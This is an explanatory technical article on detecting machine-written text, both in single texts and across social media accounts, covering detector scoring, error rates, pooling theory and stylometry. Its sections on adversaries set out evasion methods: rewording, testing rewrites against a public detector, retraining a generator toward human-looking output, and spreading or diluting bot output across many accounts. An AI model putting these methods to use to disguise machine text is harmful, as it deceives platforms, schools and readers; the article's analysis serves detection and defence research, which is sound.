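# Account-level and text-level detection of machine-written content under adversarial pressure

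## Detectors, error rates and the unit being judged

AI text detection means judging from a text's wording whether a person or a large language model wrote it. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word; ChatGPT runs on one. Schools, conference committees and grant agencies increasingly use commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram, according to *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026). Social media platforms also have to deal with accounts that post machine-written text in bulk.

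Most research concerns text-level detection, which means deciding from one text alone whether a machine wrote it. Account-level detection means deciding, from many texts by one source, whether a machine writes for that source. The source may be a social media account, a student, an applicant or a peer reviewer. Pooling connects the two by combining the scores or verdicts on several texts into one decision. It reduces random error, so a detector that errs at random on single essays will err less on the average of ten. It does not remove constant error. If a person's ordinary prose resembles a model's output, it will do so in all ten essays, and the average will be off by the same amount. A writer trying to escape detection can add another constant error by disguising every text in the same way.

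Researchers have no agreed definition of machine-written text, and *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) describes this as a major source of difficulty for the field. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, count any natural-language text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes a student's own essay after a model has corrected its grammar. Experiments usually avoid the problem by comparing unaided human writing with text that a model generated from a prompt. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well detectors handle mixed texts.

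### How a detector turns a text into a score

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describe a detector as a function that takes in a text and returns one number, which the user then compares with a cut-off. Nearly all detectors have this form, but they differ in how they produce the number.

One family of methods works from token probabilities. A token is a word or word fragment. At each position in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one can look up the probability it gave to the token that actually stands there. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity:

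log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it), for a passage of L tokens.

Language models tend to pick more probable tokens than people do, so low perplexity points to a machine. But an unusual prompt can raise the perplexity of machine text, and the detector never sees the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text because capybaras and black holes rarely appear in the same sentence.

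Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models. It divides the log-perplexity of the passage under one model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly, on average, one model's next-token predictions match the other's on the same passage. The denominator estimates how unpredictable the passage would be for any machine, so the ratio shows whether the actual word choices are more surprising than that estimate. Human text averages around 1. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars classified it as machine-written. The method can also misclassify human texts that models have memorised, such as the US Constitution, which scores 0.76.

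Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, correct for context differently. They let a model draw some 10,000 alternative tokens at each position and compute

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p(x) is the probability of the passage as it stands, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the alternatives. The score is thus a count of standard deviations. Machine passages typically land near 3 and human ones near 0. Neither method needs the model that wrote the text, since another model can stand in for it, and both are still standard baselines. *SPADE* (2026), for instance, runs them with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models as well as an older Falcon pair.

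To train a classifier, a developer collects texts of known origin, labels them human or machine, and adjusts a language model (often RoBERTa, a small model suited to classification) until its output separates the two groups. Such classifiers do very well on text like their training data and worse on new topics, new generators or altered text. OpenAI withdrew its classifier for ChatGPT output, citing low accuracy. *CrisisFake* (2026) includes a test that needs no training, which asks a language model whether a text is human or AI and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

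The third family compares writing style. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, use a style embedding, a model that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author lie close together whatever their topic. They trained it on Reddit comments by five million people, bringing samples one author wrote at different times closer together and moving samples by different authors apart. The user supplies a few texts known to come from a machine, and the method measures the cosine similarity between their embedding and that of the new texts. It can handle new models without retraining, but someone has to obtain the examples. A teacher, for instance, could use essays caught with invented references. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) also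 notes that style embeddings tend to capture topic as well as style.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into its model's output. A writer who chooses the model can avoid watermark detection by using one without a watermark.

### Thresholds and errors

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to texts it rates as more machine-like, and flags any text that scores above a threshold. Five human texts score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five machine texts score 35, 60, 80, 85 and 90. With a threshold of 50, the detector flags one of the five human texts, a false positive rate of 20%, and four of the five machine texts, a true positive rate of 80%. Raising the threshold to 75 lowers the false positive rate to 0%, but it also lowers the true positive rate to 60%, because the detector now misses the machine text that scored 60.

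AUROC sums up the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the machine text scores higher in 22 of the 25 machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many machine-written texts when few false positives are allowed. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on ChatGPT stories but catches 87% of them at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98% at 10%. Accusations require a low false positive rate, so Hans and colleagues report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They find that AUROC often fails to track performance when the false positive rate is below 1%. None of these figures gives the share of flagged writers who are guilty, because that also depends on how common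 machine writing is among the people examined.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A text-level detector classifies individual texts, while an account-level detector classifies whole accounts, so a false positive is a human-written text in the first case and a person in the second. Error rates have to be counted in the matching unit. A 5% false positive rate on human posts is compatible with almost any rate on human accounts, and vice versa, depending on how the detector combines posts. A yes-or-no label for accounts also requires a rule, fixed in advance, for whether a mixed account counts as machine-written, such as one whose owner writes nine posts by hand and generates the tenth.

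A third question is what share of a collection is machine-written. Population-level estimation answers this without judging any single text or writer. Crothers and colleagues mention a project that sent GPT-2 text to a US federal comment website until it made up half of all comments. For an agency in that position, the share of machine-written comments may matter more than who submitted them. Even a weak detector can be used to estimate the share, provided its error rates hold for that particular collection. If a detector flags 60% of machine-written texts, 5% of human-written ones and 16% of the whole collection, the machine-written share is (16 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 20%, although nobody could say with confidence which texts make up that fifth. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) criticizes people who deploy detectors for routinely confusing estimating a proportion with classifying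 a text, and then expecting one to provide what only the other can.

### Why short posts force the issue

A token-probability score is roughly an average over tokens, so it is noisier when the text is short. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) give the standard deviation of the score of an n-token passage as σ/√(ρn), where σ is the standard deviation of a single token's score and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for the overlap in information between neighbouring tokens. Scores for human texts therefore vary more as the texts get shorter, and more of them cross a fixed threshold. In theory, a threshold that gives 1% false positives at one length gives 12.2% at a quarter of that length.

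They then tested Binoculars on encyclopedia entries, news items and product reviews, with machine text from two small open models. The middle column of the table below uses a separate threshold for each text length, set to flag 5% of human texts. The last column uses the 200-token threshold for every length.

| Tokens in the passage | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged by the 200-token threshold |
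|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

A post of 280 characters has around 60 tokens. At that length the detector misses more than three machine texts in four.

Janga and Zhan also give a formula for the length needed to reach a chosen true positive rate:

n* = (1/ρ) × [(a·σ₀ + b·σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean token scores of human and machine text, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and a and b are constants that increase as we allow fewer false positives and fewer misses, respectively. The text required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the means, so an evader who halves the gap quadruples the text the detector needs. For plain log-likelihood, catching 80% of machine text at a 5% false positive rate would take about 1,100 tokens, or some fifteen to twenty posts. This figure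 is an extrapolation, since the measurements stop at 200 tokens.

Trained classifiers perform better than token-probability methods. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on 22 languages and five social media platforms. The token-probability methods reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75, while classifiers trained on the same kind of posts reached 0.95 to 0.98. On scientific text, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports about 0.85 at 25 characters and 0.99 at 200, with a separate classifier trained for each length. Detectors can therefore work on short text if they are trained on that kind of short text, but longer text still helps. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), a study of bot messages on Reddit and Telegram, the best classifier's AUROC was about 7.5% higher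 on messages of more than 150 characters than on messages of 50. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the human texts its classifier wrongly flagged were also shorter, averaging 221 words, compared with 421 for those it cleared.

### Ways of pooling

The simplest remedy is to join an author's posts into one long text and score that. This assumes that one writer produced all of them in the same way. If half are machine-written, the joined text gets a middling score that describes neither half. Joining the posts also gives the model little useful context for the opening of each post, because the text before it comes from an unrelated one.

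Averaging the scores of separate posts avoids the false joins, but it assumes that scores from different posts are comparable, which they may not be. In Janga and Zhan's data, the mean log-likelihood of human text is −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10, so an account that posts one-liners would look more human just because its posts are short. A plain average also gives a ten-token reply the same weight as a long post.

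Adding log-likelihood ratios across an account's posts deals with both problems. Each post contributes the logarithm of how much more common its score is among machine posts of that length than among human ones. A score four times as common among machine posts adds log 4, and one twice as common among human posts subtracts log 2. A very short post adds almost nothing because the two distributions nearly coincide at that length. If the posts are independent and both distributions are known, no other rule catches more machine accounts at the same false positive rate. The second condition is the weak point under attack, because the adversary chooses the distribution its text comes from and the detector's owner has not measured it.

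Counting flagged posts uses only the detector's verdict on each post and discards the score. Suppose each account has 20 posts of 50 tokens, and Binoculars flags 5% of human posts and 21.6% of machine posts, as in the table. A rule that flags any account with four or more flagged posts would catch about 65% of machine accounts and wrongly flag 1.6% of human ones, a large improvement over judging a single post. This calculation assumes that flags fall independently and that every person has the same 5% false-positive rate. Someone whose own rate is 25% would be flagged 77% of the time.

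The crudest rule is to flag an account on any single hit. People probably apply it without noticing when they check a student's essays one after another and stop at the first alarm. With 20 posts and a 5% false positive rate per post, the rule flags 64% of human accounts. Lowering that to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.05% per post. The rule makes sense where one machine-written text is itself the offence and the detector's false positive rate is that low.

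Style embedding models can do the pooling themselves. The model of Rivera Soto and colleagues uses a learned rule to combine several documents of about 128 tokens each into one embedding. They reasoned that a habit such as using a favourite rare word only shows after many sentences. How well the rule works depends on how typical the training accounts are of the accounts it is later applied to.

### An author-level score in practice

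*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes an experimental program for controlling one's Bluesky feed that shows readers how machine-written an account appears. Its detector, Binoculars, requires at least 64 tokens, and most posts are shorter, so the server joins an author's recent posts, aiming for 900 characters. It skips authors with fewer than 280 characters and sends at most 4,000 to the detector. It converts the Binoculars ratio into a score from 0 to 100, stores it for seven days and displays it on every post by that author. Simpler versions show only a yes-or-no marker for scores above 25, a cut-off the designers set low so that people would see the marker in a short session. The designers note that the score is not a calibrated probability.

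Nine hundred characters of English come to roughly 200 tokens, the length at which Binoculars detected 59% of machine texts in Janga and Zhan's test. Joined posts are probably harder than the continuous passages used there. The feed-control study did not test the score's accuracy, but it did record how ten participants reacted to it. One pressed "rarely show" on individual posts because they carried the marker, and another wanted a way to contest it. The marker thus turned a judgement about an account into a judgement about single posts, including any that the author wrote by hand. Five participants preferred the graded number to the yes-or-no marker, which they found too categorical.

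### What an adversary can do

Hans and colleagues explicitly make no guarantees for cases where a motivated adversary tries to fool their system. How much this matters depends on what the adversary can do.

The easiest attack is rewording. The writer generates a text, then edits it by hand, passes it through a second model, or prompts for a different style. This takes time but no knowledge of the detector. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* points out that people who write everything themselves may also reword their text to remove phrases they fear look machine-made.

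An adversary who can query the detector can check whether a rewrite passes instead of guessing. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) assumes an adversary who sees only the final label, not the score or the detector's inner workings, and who submits each rewrite once. That is enough access to collect the rewrites that pass and use them as examples for the next attempt. A public detector website gives anyone the same access.

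With more skill and computing power, the adversary can retrain the generator. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, distinguish this from rewording text after it is generated. The attacker has a model produce pairs of answers, uses a detector to pick the more human-looking answer in each pair, and trains the model to produce answers like those. Everything the model writes is then disguised, with no extra work per text.

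An operator can also attack pooling by managing several accounts, a tactic with no counterpart for single texts. Crothers and colleagues note that grey-market tools for automating social media accounts already exist and that generated text could be fed directly into them. An operator with a hundred accounts can spread the output so thinly that each account has little text to pool, and Pilot gives no score to an account with fewer than 280 characters of recent text. The operator can also mix in human posts to lower an account's average score, or drop an account once it is flagged. One operator may also combine methods, running a retrained model, testing its output against the detector, and giving each account a different style.

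## Theory: what pooling many posts can and cannot do

The overlap between human and machine writing limits every detector. It is usually measured by the total variation distance (TV). For any collection of texts, such as all texts containing the word "moreover", a machine text and a human text each have some chance of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all possible collections. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both.

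### The ceiling for a single text

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some collection of texts, so its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) cannot differ by more than TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn this into a ceiling on AUROC. They start from

TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1).

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at an FPR of 1 − TV, and stays there. Above it lies a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

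AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a distance of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.595, little better than guessing, and no detector can catch more than 11% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the equivalent limit on errors. If half the texts are machine-written, even a detector with perfect information about both distributions would misclassify (1 − TV)/2 of them, which is 45% here. Catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

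Nobody knows the actual distance, because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. As evidence, they sorted all tokens into five classes, replaced each token with its class, and compared the resulting sequences in human web text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The distance was smaller for larger models. This is weak evidence about current models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the five classes discard nearly everything a detector would use.

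John Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that language models pick their words with a pseudorandom number generator, so a given starting number, or seed, always produces the same text. Machine output is then a set of fixed strings that a person would almost never type, which puts the distance near 1 and makes the ceiling meaningless. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that no detector could exploit this in a feasible computing time without the seed. For detectors that can run in practice, the ceiling rises negligibly.

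### Many independent texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the ceiling for one text but point out that a social media account supplies many. Their proof works by counting. Suppose the distance is δ. Then there is a collection of texts into which human texts fall with some probability p and machine texts with probability p + δ. Among n independent texts, about pn human ones or (p + δ)n machine ones will fall into it. The gap between these counts grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in each count grows only with the square root of n. A detector can therefore flag any account whose count exceeds (p + δ/2)n, and each of its two error rates is at most exp(−nδ²/2). The distance between n human texts and n machine texts is then

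TV(n) ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2),

which approaches 1 exponentially fast for any δ above zero. According to their theorem, reaching an AUROC of ε takes a number of texts of the order

n ≈ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.95, this is 100 × log 20, or about 300 texts. The proof has 2 instead of 1 in the numerator of the fraction inside the logarithm, which gives 369.

The proof has a small gap because it puts TV(n) into the formula for the ceiling as if the best detector always reached that ceiling. The best detector, which compares the likelihood of the texts under the two sources, is certain to achieve TPR − FPR = TV at only one threshold. The result still holds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, a random human account's count is at least as high as a random machine account's with probability at most exp(−nδ²). The AUROC is therefore at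 least 1 − exp(−nδ²), which reaches 0.95 at 300 texts.

### How to read the number

The theorem's notation normally marks a minimum, but the argument shows only that 300 texts are enough. Two invented cases, both with a distance of 0.1, show how much the number needed can vary. In the first, a phrase appears in 10% of machine texts and no human texts. An AUROC of 0.95 then takes 22 texts, because a single occurrence is enough to identify a machine. In the second, a feature appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of machine texts. Each text is only weak evidence, so the same AUROC takes about 135 texts.

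*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives the general range. While the distance for n texts is still well below 1, it lies between the order of √n·δ and n·δ, and both extremes occur. The number of texts needed therefore lies between the order of 1/δ and 1/δ². The Hellinger divergence, unlike total variation, determines where in that range a given pair of sources falls. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) describes the classical result that, when both sources are equally likely beforehand, the number needed is roughly log(1/error) divided by this divergence. The divergence is 0.051 for the telltale phrase and 0.005 for the shared feature.

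Pensia and colleagues also show that the number of texts needed can change when people and machines swap roles. Suppose 1% of accounts are machines and the overall error must stay below 0.1%. If machines leave a phrase in 10% of their texts that people never use, 22 texts per account are enough. If instead people leave a trace in 10% of their texts that machines never do, such as a certain kind of typing error, the detector has to flag accounts that lack the trace. That takes 66 texts, because in a shorter sample too many people would show no trace by chance.

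An AUROC of 0.95 is also a modest target. With the shared feature, pooling 135 texts per account reaches it but detects only half of machine accounts at a 1% false positive rate. Detecting 90% at that rate takes about 320 texts.

### Texts that depend on one another

Sadasivan and colleagues replied that independent samples may not exist in practice, since sentences in a document are correlated. Large samples may also be unavailable, because a teacher can hardly ask for several essays per assignment, and a bot's posts may have had human help.

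Chakraborty and colleagues have a further theorem for dependent texts. It divides an account's texts into groups, for instance by topic. The groups are independent of one another, but the texts within a group are not. Group j contains c(j) texts, and its dependence has a strength ρ(j) between 0 and 1. (This is unrelated to the ρ in Janga and Zhan's formula for tokens.) Within a group, the expected value of the next text is

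ρ × (average of the group's earlier texts) + (1 − ρ) × (general average).

Write D for the sum of (c(j) − 1)·ρ(j) over all groups, and K for (1/δ²)·log(1/(1 − ε)). The number of texts needed is then of the order

n ≈ K + D/δ + √(K·D/δ).

If ρ is zero everywhere, only K remains, which is the result for independent texts. The constants in this proof are looser, so for δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.95 it gives 508 texts even without dependence. With five threads of eleven posts each and ρ = 0.1, D equals 5 and the figure rises to 693.

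The formula covers only weak dependence, because the inequality behind it works only if D/n is less than δ/2. If all of an account's posts form one group, D/n is almost equal to ρ, so for δ = 0.1 the theorem applies only if ρ is below about 0.05. Collecting more posts does not help, because D grows along with n. If the posts come from separate threads, one can avoid this problem by treating each thread as a single long text and counting threads instead of posts. But that works only if the threads are independent of one another, which they may not be, since they share an author.

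The model also leaves out permanent differences between people. In it, for any ρ below 1, a writer's average score eventually drifts back to the general average, which would not happen for someone whose prose always scores as slightly machine-like.

### An account is one person

The general average is a doubtful notion. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, because a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild taking an exam and a scientist writing in a second language are not samples from one stable source. Machine writing has no single distribution either, since output varies with the model, the prompt and later editing. Schnell therefore replaces the two distributions with two families of distributions. A detector for general use has to work for many pairs of human and machine distributions, and how well it separates one pair is little evidence that it will separate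 the others. A longer text does not by itself guarantee that the error will fall to zero.

The theorem for independent texts compares n machine texts with n texts drawn from human writing at large, as if a different random person had written each one. But an account's posts all come from the same person. Suppose 10% of people write exactly as the machine does. Human writing at large still differs from machine writing, so the theorem implies that detection becomes near-perfect with enough texts. Yet a detector will flag those people exactly as often as it flags machines, however many posts it is given. If it may flag no more than 1% of human accounts, it can catch at most 10% of machine accounts. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly conclude that when a model's writing resembles that of certain people, a detector of single texts must either flag those people or miss the model.

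Differences of degree have a similar effect. Let each post's score be the average for its class (human or machine), plus an offset that belongs to the writer, plus random variation from post to post. If the offsets have variance τ² and the random variation has variance σ², then the average of an account's n posts has variance

τ² + σ²/n.

Pooling shrinks only σ²/n. However many posts a detector averages, the variance never falls below τ².

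The table uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. Human accounts have a mean score of 0 and machine accounts a mean of 1. Scores within an account have a standard deviation of 1. Account offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, for machines as well as people, since operators use different models and prompts. All distributions are normal. The middle column uses a threshold that actually flags 1% of human accounts. The last column shows the results if the detector's owner ignores the offsets and sets the threshold as if all posts were independent draws with a standard deviation of 1.

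| Posts per account | Machine accounts caught at a true 1% false positive rate | Humans flagged if the threshold assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 50 | 34% | 26% |
| 500 | 37% | 42% |
| No limit | 37% | 50% |

With fifty posts, the average has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.02), or 0.52. The correct threshold is therefore 1.21, which is above the mean of the machine accounts, so the detector misses most of them. Someone who assumes the posts are independent calculates a standard deviation of 0.14 and sets the threshold at 0.33, expecting to catch nearly every machine account while flagging 1% of people, but the detector actually flags 26% of people. The error grows with more posts, because the threshold moves towards the human mean while the spread of human accounts hardly changes.

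In this example, fifty posts by one person carry as much information about the class as 4.6 posts by different people, and adding more posts by that person can never raise this figure above five. Under the dependence model, the best forecast of someone's next score after fifty posts puts a weight of 0.93 on that person's own average, far above the limit of 0.05 in the theorem for dependent texts.

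The limit depends on the size of the offsets relative to the gap between the class means. If the offsets had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, pooling unlimited posts would catch 95% of machine accounts. Offsets do occur in practice, and *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that the results of ten detectors all differed significantly with the writer's language level. A detector's owner can avoid the error in the last column by setting the threshold on whole accounts. To do this, the owner averages the same number of posts from each of several hundred known human accounts and chooses a threshold above 99% of those averages. The false positive rate is then right for similar accounts, but the detector still misses most machine accounts.

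Chakraborty and colleagues see the diversity of human writing as an advantage for detection because it makes the human distribution hard for any model to match exactly. This keeps δ above zero for human writing as a whole. But diversity also means large offsets, and an evader only has to write like some plausible person, not match the whole human distribution.

The 37% limit applies to a detector that uses only the average score. Enough posts would in principle reveal a source's whole distribution, and a detector that used all of it could keep improving as long as no machine wrote exactly like any person. The relevant theory is robust hypothesis testing, which Peter Huber introduced in 1965 and which *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) develops further. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one. The two distributions, one from each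 set, that are hardest to tell apart are called the least favourable pair. A guarantee for everyone has to hold for that pair, and an adversary who can retrain a model has some choice over the machine distribution in it.

### Testing after every post

An account's posts arrive over time, and each time a platform repeats a test on them, it risks another false alarm. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. For each new post, the method draws a text from a pool of human writing, and the gambler bets on how the two detector scores will differ. If the account has the same mean score as the pool, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A platform can therefore check after every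 post, flag the account when wealth reaches 20, and keep the false positive rate at or below 5% over the account's life.

Because people differ, Chen and Wang count an account as a machine only if its mean score differs from the pool's by more than a fixed tolerance. The closer the actual gap is to the tolerance, the longer detection takes. In their tests on news articles, the best detectors identified a machine source after about 100 texts when Chen and Wang set the tolerance from the known difference between two human collections. When they had to estimate the tolerance and the range of the scores from small samples, the two best detectors slowed only slightly, but most of those that used the small language model GPT-Neo needed around 300 texts.

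The guarantee protects only people whose offset lies within the tolerance. If the test runs long enough, it will flag everyone else, including people who score as unusually human, because it looks for a difference in either direction. In the invented population above, 32% of people fall outside a tolerance of 0.5. Reducing that to 1% requires a tolerance of 1.29, which only 28% of machine accounts exceed. Chen and Wang's method for estimating the tolerance does not solve this problem. They repeatedly split twenty human texts at random into two groups and compared the groups' averages, which measures chance differences between batches of text rather than lasting differences between authors.

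### What an adversary can change

An operator can reduce n by spreading the same output over more accounts. Suppose an operator has 3,000 posts, and the detector uses the feature that appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of machine texts, with no writer offsets. If the operator uses ten accounts with 300 posts each, the detector has an 88% chance of catching each account at a 1% false positive rate. With a hundred accounts of 30 posts each, that chance falls to about 11%, so the detector would catch around 11 accounts and miss the other 89. Pooling posts across the accounts would undo the split, but the platform would first need other evidence that the accounts belong together. Splitting matters less if writers have offsets, because long histories then help the detector less. In the table above, going from fifty posts per account to ten lowers the detection rate from 34% to 26%.

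Operators can dilute an account by mixing in human posts. If a share π of the account's posts is machine-written and the rest come from the human distribution, the account's distance from a human one falls from δ to πδ. The number of posts needed for detection grows by a factor of up to 1/π², so an account that is one-tenth machine-written may need a hundred times as many. The factor is smaller when machine posts contain a distinctive marker. For the telltale phrase that people never use, diluting the account to one-tenth raises the requirement from 22 posts to 230, about tenfold. To dilute an account, however, operators must find human text and publish less of their own.

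The adversary can also reduce δ by rewording the text or retraining the model. Chakraborty and colleagues note that models built to write well, rather than to deceive, may have no reason to approach the human distribution. An evader does, because text closer to that distribution is harder to detect.

The table compares the two illustrations. The middle column uses the independent-text formula with δ = 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.95. The last column uses the invented population with offsets, at a 1% false positive rate, and assumes that each change reduces δ and the gap between the class means by the same factor.

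| What the adversary does | Posts that suffice if all are independent | Machine accounts caught with unlimited posts if writers have offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 37% |
| Writes half of the posts by hand | 1,200 | 9% |
| Halves the difference from human text | 1,200 | 9% |
| Does both | 4,800 | 3% |

If posts are independent, evasion only delays detection, since a platform can keep collecting posts until it has enough. With offsets, each evasive change lowers the limit on detection, and collecting more posts cannot raise that limit.

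### Comparing an account with its own past

Comparing an account's recent posts with its own earlier ones can remove the offset. If the same person wrote both sets, the offset appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With m earlier and n recent posts, the difference has variance σ²(1/m + 1/n), which shrinks to zero as m and n both grow.

With the same invented numbers and fifty posts in each period, the difference between an account's two mean scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 for someone who keeps writing by hand, and a threshold of 0.47 flags 1% of such people. If an account switches to a machine, its mean rises by 1 on average, but the change varies because the machine source's offset replaces the person's. Comparing accounts with their own earlier posts catches 77% of those that switch, while comparing them with people in general catches 34%. With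 unlimited posts, comparing accounts with their own earlier posts would catch 92%.

This works only if the earlier posts are human and the person's offset stays the same. An account that a machine has run from the start shows no change and passes. New accounts have no history, so an operator who spreads output over fresh accounts also escapes this test. People's writing changes too, as they learn a language, take up new topics or move from short replies to long posts. If such changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 between the two periods, the threshold of 0.47 flags 10% of honest writers instead of 1%, and collecting more posts does not remove this error. Studies over time would need to measure how much people's writing changes.

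Supervised writing, which Schnell lists among the ways to gather new evidence, could supply a baseline known to be human, although people may write differently under supervision. Even a sound baseline does not stop an adversary who trains a model on the account's earlier posts. Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling on detection applies to any two distributions, including one person's writing and a model's imitation of it.

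## Authorship studies: how well disguised writing hides its author

A writer's constant offset is a source of error for a machine-text detector, but researchers use it to identify who wrote a text. In stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, researchers assume that people have lasting habits, such as preferring "since" to "because". According to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one such choice typically carries less than one bit of information, so researchers combine hundreds of features over thousands of words. In the early 1960s the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used this approach to determine who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, anonymous essays from the late 18th century supporting the US Constitution. Since about 2006, researchers have also studied what happens when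 writers disguise their style.

### Attribution, verification and account linking

Attribution means choosing an author from a list of candidates whose writing is known. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, give the example of an employer who wants to find out which of 100 employees posted an anonymous open letter. A method that must always pick someone will accuse an innocent employee if the real author is not on the list. Wang (2023), in the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, notes that attribution usually needs several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and several hundred words of the anonymous text. The known writing and the anonymous text should also be similar in genre, and the anonymous text should not be heavily edited.

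Verification means deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, share an author. The answer can be no for every candidate author, so it has a false positive rate, as machine-text detection does. Comparing an account's recent writing with its earlier writing is a verification problem.

Account linking applies verification to many pairs of accounts, for example to find a banned user's new account. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A set of 5,000 accounts contains about 12.5 million pairs, so a false positive rate of 0.1% per pair would produce about 12,500 false links.

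### How accuracy grows with the number of posts

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested attribution with 100,000 blogs. They removed a few posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous and tried to identify the blog they came from. To exclude topic, they described each post by about 1,200 features, such as the frequency of uppercase words and of function words like "the" and "since". With three anonymous posts, the first guess was right 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts. With one post it was right about 7.5% of the time, and with ten posts 25%. When authors had 40 to 50 known posts instead of the average 20, accuracy with three anonymous posts rose to 30–35%.

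Going from one post to three added more than twelve percentage points, while going from three to ten added only five. A constant component of the error would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of known text.

A second experiment shows a constant error more directly. Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs with the same owner, removed one blog from each pair and searched for the other among the 100,000. They had a whole anonymous blog to work with instead of three posts, but accuracy fell to about 12%. People write differently on a cooking blog and a political one, and the extra posts did not make up for that difference. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) likewise found that standard methods do worse when the known and anonymous texts come from different platforms.

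Attribution is more reliable when uncertain guesses are discarded. In the blog experiment, over 80% of the confident guesses were correct, but keeping only those guesses cut the share of authors identified from 20% to 10%. For matches across different blogs by the same person, a similar cut brought the accuracy of confident guesses to just over 50%.

Later researchers trained style embeddings for the task. Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, used 300 million Reddit comments by a million users to train a model that turns up to 16 posts into a single embedding. They then took posts by each of about 111,000 authors, ranked other samples by similarity, and checked how high the same author's sample ranked. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right sample always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

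| Posts per sample | Averaging the embeddings of single posts | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.205 | 0.358 |
| 12 | 0.282 | 0.516 |
| 16 | 0.347 | 0.632 |

Both columns rise with the number of posts, but the learned combination does far better than the average at every size. Averaging evidently discards information about the author. This supports the theoretical point that the limit on average scores need not apply to a machine-text detector that uses more than the average.

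However, much of this information comes from the hour of each post and the subreddit (topical forum) in which it appeared, rather than from style. With 16 posts, the text alone gives 0.372, adding the hour raises this to about 0.45, and adding the subreddit raises it above 0.63. An operator can change posting times and forums without changing the text.

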